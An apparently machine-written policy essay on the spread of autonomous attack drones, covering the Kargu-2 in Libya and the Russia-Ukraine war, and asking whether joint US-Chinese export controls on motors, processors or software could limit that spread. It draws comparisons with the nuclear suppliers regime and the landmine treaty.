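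In spring 2020 Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish help, drove back the warlord Khalifa Haftar's forces. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored a UN arms embargo, wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter made by the Turkish state-owned company STM. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

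The panel did not establish that a machine had hunted people on its own, though some newspapers reported this as the first case. It listed several types of drone in the same sentence and did not say which of them attacked what. An operator can also fly a Kargu-2 by hand, and the panel did not say whether anyone had used the autonomous mode. Al-Monitor (2021) noted that the panel did not specify whether anyone died. The report's phrase "significant casualties" seems, in context, to refer to Haftar's air-defence systems.

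STM, the Turkish maker of the Kargu-2 drone, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM's marketing had suggested that it could, advertising machine learning that let the drone respond to targets including people. The marketing text appears in a Verge article reproduced in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, where the analyst Zachary Kallenborn also points out that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether it is working autonomously or under manual control.

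The panel had much better evidence about the exports. It held Turkey responsible for sending the Kargu-2 in breach of the embargo. It also listed an Israeli-made Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, but did not name the sender. On Haftar's side, it found that the United Arab Emirates had moved at least nine Chinese-made Wing Loong II drones from Libya to a base in Egypt. In June 2020, Turkish frigates blocked three attempts by a European naval mission to inspect a ship carrying military vehicles.

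Of these weapons, a US-Chinese promise to restrict exports would have affected only the Wing Loongs, and only if Beijing had enforced conditions on how the Emirates used them. Libya was also under a binding embargo, which is stronger than anything a working group is likely to produce.

### Autonomy in more recent wars

In 2025 neither Russia nor Ukraine was yet using AI drones at scale, according to an Institute for the Study of War report cited in Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* describes the TFL-1, an add-on module that lets various drone models finish an attack on a target an operator has already picked. It quotes Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator, as saying that people still play a significant part in every system now deployed, though the Hornet seems to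 be an exception.

Russia seems to have gone further. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, and that some Russian designs can find, select and attack targets without an operator. According to a summary on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, told the Financial Times that when jamming affects such a drone, its standard program keeps looking for a target until it runs out of fuel, while another program makes it strike wherever it is. The analyst Rob Lee says that automatic recognition still makes a significant number of errors, and that Russia wants to put AI into more of its drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027 (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026)).

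Outsiders can still misjudge how autonomous a drone is, as they may have done in Libya. In March 2026 a drone that looked like a Russian Lancet crashed in central Kyiv. It had coloured circles like those on the V2U, and some experts concluded that it belonged to an AI-controlled swarm. Beskrestnov thought that Russia had dropped the debris from another drone to mislead people, according to Geekweek's *Tajemniczy incydent w centrum Kijowa. Czy Rosja ma roje dronów AI?*

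There is much less public evidence from other wars. Both sides in Sudan's civil war have used imported drones, including Turkish and Iranian models on the army's side. This shows how easily attack drones reach a poor country at war, but there does not yet seem to be good public evidence that any of them selected its own target. Most appear to have been piloted by a person or sent to fixed coordinates.

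Israel's Harpy is the clearest example of an autonomous weapon in the Middle East, and one of the oldest. Israel developed it in the 1980s, and it can circle for up to nine hours. Israel sold Harpys to China in the 1990s. Washington later pressed Israel not to upgrade them, and Israel complied, but Chinese engineers already had Harpys to study. China has since displayed a very similar weapon of its own, the ASN-301.

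Iran's Shahed-136, a cheap long-range attack drone, has spread in the same way. Russia first imported it and now builds its own version, the Geran-2. In December 2025 the US military announced that it had sent a squadron of drones modelled on the Shahed to the Middle East. It said they were designed to operate autonomously, though this may refer only to navigation.

Engineers can learn from a single damaged drone. Ukraine's Bumblebee drone, which finishes an attack on its own after its operator locks onto a target, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025. Russian specialists examined a captured Bumblebee and wrote two technical intelligence reports on it, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*. They considered it a prototype with many limitations but expected the technology to prove effective.

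### A small attack drone, part by part

An operator might fly a quadcopter towards a truck and have it complete the attack by itself if jamming cuts the link. Fully autonomous drones can use the same hardware, so an export rule that covered this drone's parts would also cover many of theirs. The last column is a judgement about an export rule enforced by both Washington and Beijing.

| Part | Who supplies it | Could a joint US-Chinese export rule reach it? |
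|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Workshops almost anywhere | No |
| Motors | Mostly China, which also dominates production of the magnets inside them | Yes, especially through the magnets |
| Flight controller | Mostly China | Partly, since a buyer can build one from ordinary chips and free designs |
| Camera | Mostly China | Thermal cameras, yes; daytime cameras, hardly, because so many civilian products use them |
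| Processor | American designers such as Nvidia, often through resellers | On paper, but resale is easy |
| Recognition software | Programmers in many countries, using free models and their own footage | No |
| Warhead | Armies, or anyone who can adapt a shell or make explosives | Not through a rule about drones |

Ukraine has spent years trying to stop buying from China, so its experience shows which of these parts are hard to replace. Militarnyi reports that Ukrainian companies make 85% of their frames at home, but no more than 25% of their motors, thermal cameras and flight-control boards, and almost none of their daytime cameras.

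The overall figures are harder to interpret because they measure different things. A brief from FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, puts China's share of Ukraine's drone-related imports at nearly 89% by value in the first half of 2024. The Public's *Ukraine has reached a new stage in drone production* puts China's share of the components in Ukrainian-made drones at about 38% for 2025. Ukraine's dependence on China has probably fallen, though by less than the difference between the two figures.

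Motors look like the best place for a joint rule. RUSI, a London defence think tank, finds that China dominates production of the permanent magnets used in them (RUSI 2025). CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* identifies batteries as another bottleneck, since China processes about two-thirds of the world's lithium and more than 70% of the graphite used in batteries. According to the same report, a few Western factories make the specialised semiconductors in some infrared sensors. Each country therefore controls something that the other would need to restrict.

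However, a rule on motors would hurt large armies far more than small militias, because militias need far fewer motors. Ukraine produced about two million drones in 2024, which would have needed eight million motors if all of them were quadcopters with four motors each. An armed group that wants 500 such drones needs only 2,000 motors. If 0.1% of a supply the size of Ukraine's leaked to smugglers, those 8,000 motors would be enough for four such groups. An army that wants two million drones can't rely on leaks of that size.

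The processors for 500 drones would fit in a suitcase, so a rule restricting them would be hard to enforce. Even perfect enforcement might not matter much, because a drone needs much less computing power to follow a truck that a person has already selected than to search a landscape for one.

Software is the hardest part of an autonomous weapon to control. Mishra and colleagues warn that open-source models allow terrorist groups and militias to do more damage. Scott Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a "protocol" to keep AI models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. He seemed to mean the most advanced models. A program that recognises trucks is tiny by comparison, and anyone can download one and retrain it on their own pictures.

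Making the software reliable is much more difficult. An expert interviewed by UNN said that a drone sent 200 kilometres on its own might make an error and endanger friendly troops or civilians. This risk gives a professional army a reason to wait, but it matters much less to a group that doesn't care whom it hits. Terrorists may therefore find the technology good enough to use before a careful army does.

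### The controls that exist

The main international rule on drone exports is the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, a voluntary arrangement with 35 members. The United States, Russia, Turkey and Ukraine belong to it, but China, Israel and Iran do not. Members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. A quadcopter with a two-kilogram charge is far below this limit, which is the same whether a person or a computer selects the target.

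The United States has been applying the Missile Technology Control Regime more loosely. In 2020 the first Trump administration began treating some large drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they fell below the limit, and the Biden administration kept that policy (Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*). In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing drone exports the way it reviews fighter jet exports. Reuters (2025) reported that this cleared the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers.

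The United States has also loosened its export rules for smaller drones. According to the law firm Steptoe, since August 13, 2026, American companies have been able to export most drones with a flight time under three hours and a range under 300 kilometres to most countries without a licence. The previous flight-time threshold was 30 minutes. Stricter controls still apply to drones designed for military use, to some military buyers, and to drones with sensitive thermal cameras or navigation equipment.

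*U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) reports that American officials want US companies to win customers from China and Turkey. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* argues that spreading American drones and missiles to selected countries is "part of the solution". This is reasonable if the buyer would otherwise get a similar drone from China. A joint rule could remove each government's worry that the other would make the sale, but neither could stop Turkey from making it.

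China has required licences for some drones and parts since 2023 and forbids companies to export civilian drones for military use. These controls can hurt a large buyer. The Cipher Brief reports that restrictions on flight controllers, motors and navigation cameras caused shortages in Ukrainian front-line units in 2024 and 2025. But RUSI found that China was tightening its controls on exports to Ukraine while more parts flowed to Russia. According to a Financial Times investigation summarised in DroneXL's *China vs. Ukraine* (2026), Chinese suppliers schedule factory visits so that Russian and Ukrainian buyers never meet.

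A company's promise to limit sales may not achieve much either. In October 2022 the Chinese manufacturer CUAV Technology announced limits on sales to Russia and Ukraine. Ukrainian intelligence later took apart a new Russian reconnaissance drone and found that nearly half of its components came from CUAV, according to Ukrinform's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals data on new Russian recon drone*. Middlemen may have resold the parts, so this doesn't prove the company broke its promise.

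When only one side imposes controls, buyers mostly switch suppliers. RBC-Ukraine's *Russian Shahed drones increasingly rely on Chinese parts* (2026) reports that Chinese components are replacing Western ones in Russia's Shahed-type drones. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, takes this as a sign that sanctions are working, but Russia still has its drones. A joint US-China rule would be better because China could no longer be the substitute supplier.

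The two governments seem unlikely to agree on such a rule during the war in Ukraine. If it covered every country at war, it would cut off parts to Ukraine, which the United States has armed. If each government exempted its friends, the parts would keep reaching both armies. The working group might do better to start with armed groups, which neither government wants to supply. Washington and Beijing could share serial numbers from captured drones and ask manufacturers which distributor had bought the parts.

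Such a rule will also lose force as other countries learn to make the parts. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes American measures in August 2026 as a shift towards domestic drone manufacturing and away from dependence on China. According to Kyiv Post, the Pentagon has let two Ukrainian companies that use no Chinese components compete for contracts to supply cheap attack drones. Every factory that replaces Chinese parts makes Ukraine and the United States less vulnerable to Chinese pressure, but it also gives future buyers another supplier.

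### Large weapons and cheap ones

The spread of large armed drones is easier to control because the buyer needs much more than the aircraft. The UN panel found that the Libyan government's Turkish-made TB2 drones were vulnerable on the ground, and that Russian-made air defences easily shot them down after take-off. They became effective after Turkey sent air defences, jammers, frigates and military advisers. A militia could not have supplied all of that itself. The seller also keeps some influence after the sale, because the buyer needs spare parts and training.

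If the United States, China and Russia agreed not to sell unmanned warships and "mother ship" drones, or to sell them only with a ban on resale, they would probably cover much of the possible supply. Turkey and Israel could still sell large drones, so the three powers would want them to join. The secret technology in large swarms is mostly software, which could spread quickly if it leaked.

The great powers are losing control over mid-market weapons such as long-range attack drones. A Ukrainian company, Warbirds, makes one with a range of 1,600 kilometres. Iran developed the Shahed, which has a similar range, under heavy sanctions. Such drones carry far less than 500 kilograms, so the Missile Technology Control Regime's strictest rule doesn't apply to them. But their makers still depend on imports. Ukrainian intelligence found 93 foreign-made electronic components in Russia's larger Geran-5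 (UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*).

### Nuclear suppliers and landmines

Supporters of great-power restraint can cite nuclear export controls as a precedent. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other suppliers then began to agree on common export rules, despite the Cold War. The Nuclear Suppliers Group now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004. The controls did not stop the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan from selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, probably in part because of export controls.

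Nuclear suppliers had a great advantage in limiting the spread of weapons, because nobody can make a bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to produce. A small drone has no equivalent component. Motors come closest, but factories make them by the million for toys and camera drones. The nuclear precedent is therefore much more encouraging for large unmanned ships than for quadcopters.

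Landmines are a better comparison for cheap drones, since almost any country can make either. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines has worked without the United States, China or Russia. More than 160 countries joined, dozens stopped making the mines, and legal trade in them almost ended, although armed groups went on making their own. The United States had already stopped exporting them in 1992, but it sent some to Ukraine in 2024.

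A norm against some autonomous weapons might spread in a similar way, mainly by changing what governments are willing to buy. It would have less public anger behind it at first. Campaigners against mines could point to thousands of injured civilians, whereas Blanchard and Goussac suggest that a lack of public outrage may explain the slow response to early warnings about autonomous weapons. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv could make the public angrier.

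The mine treaty also shows that countries may abandon a norm when a great power that threatens them ignores it. In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty because they feared Russia, which has used mines heavily in Ukraine. Those countries are unlikely to give up autonomous drones while Russia is using them against Kyiv. American and Chinese restraint might influence buyers in Africa or Southeast Asia, but Russia's behaviour will matter more to its neighbours.
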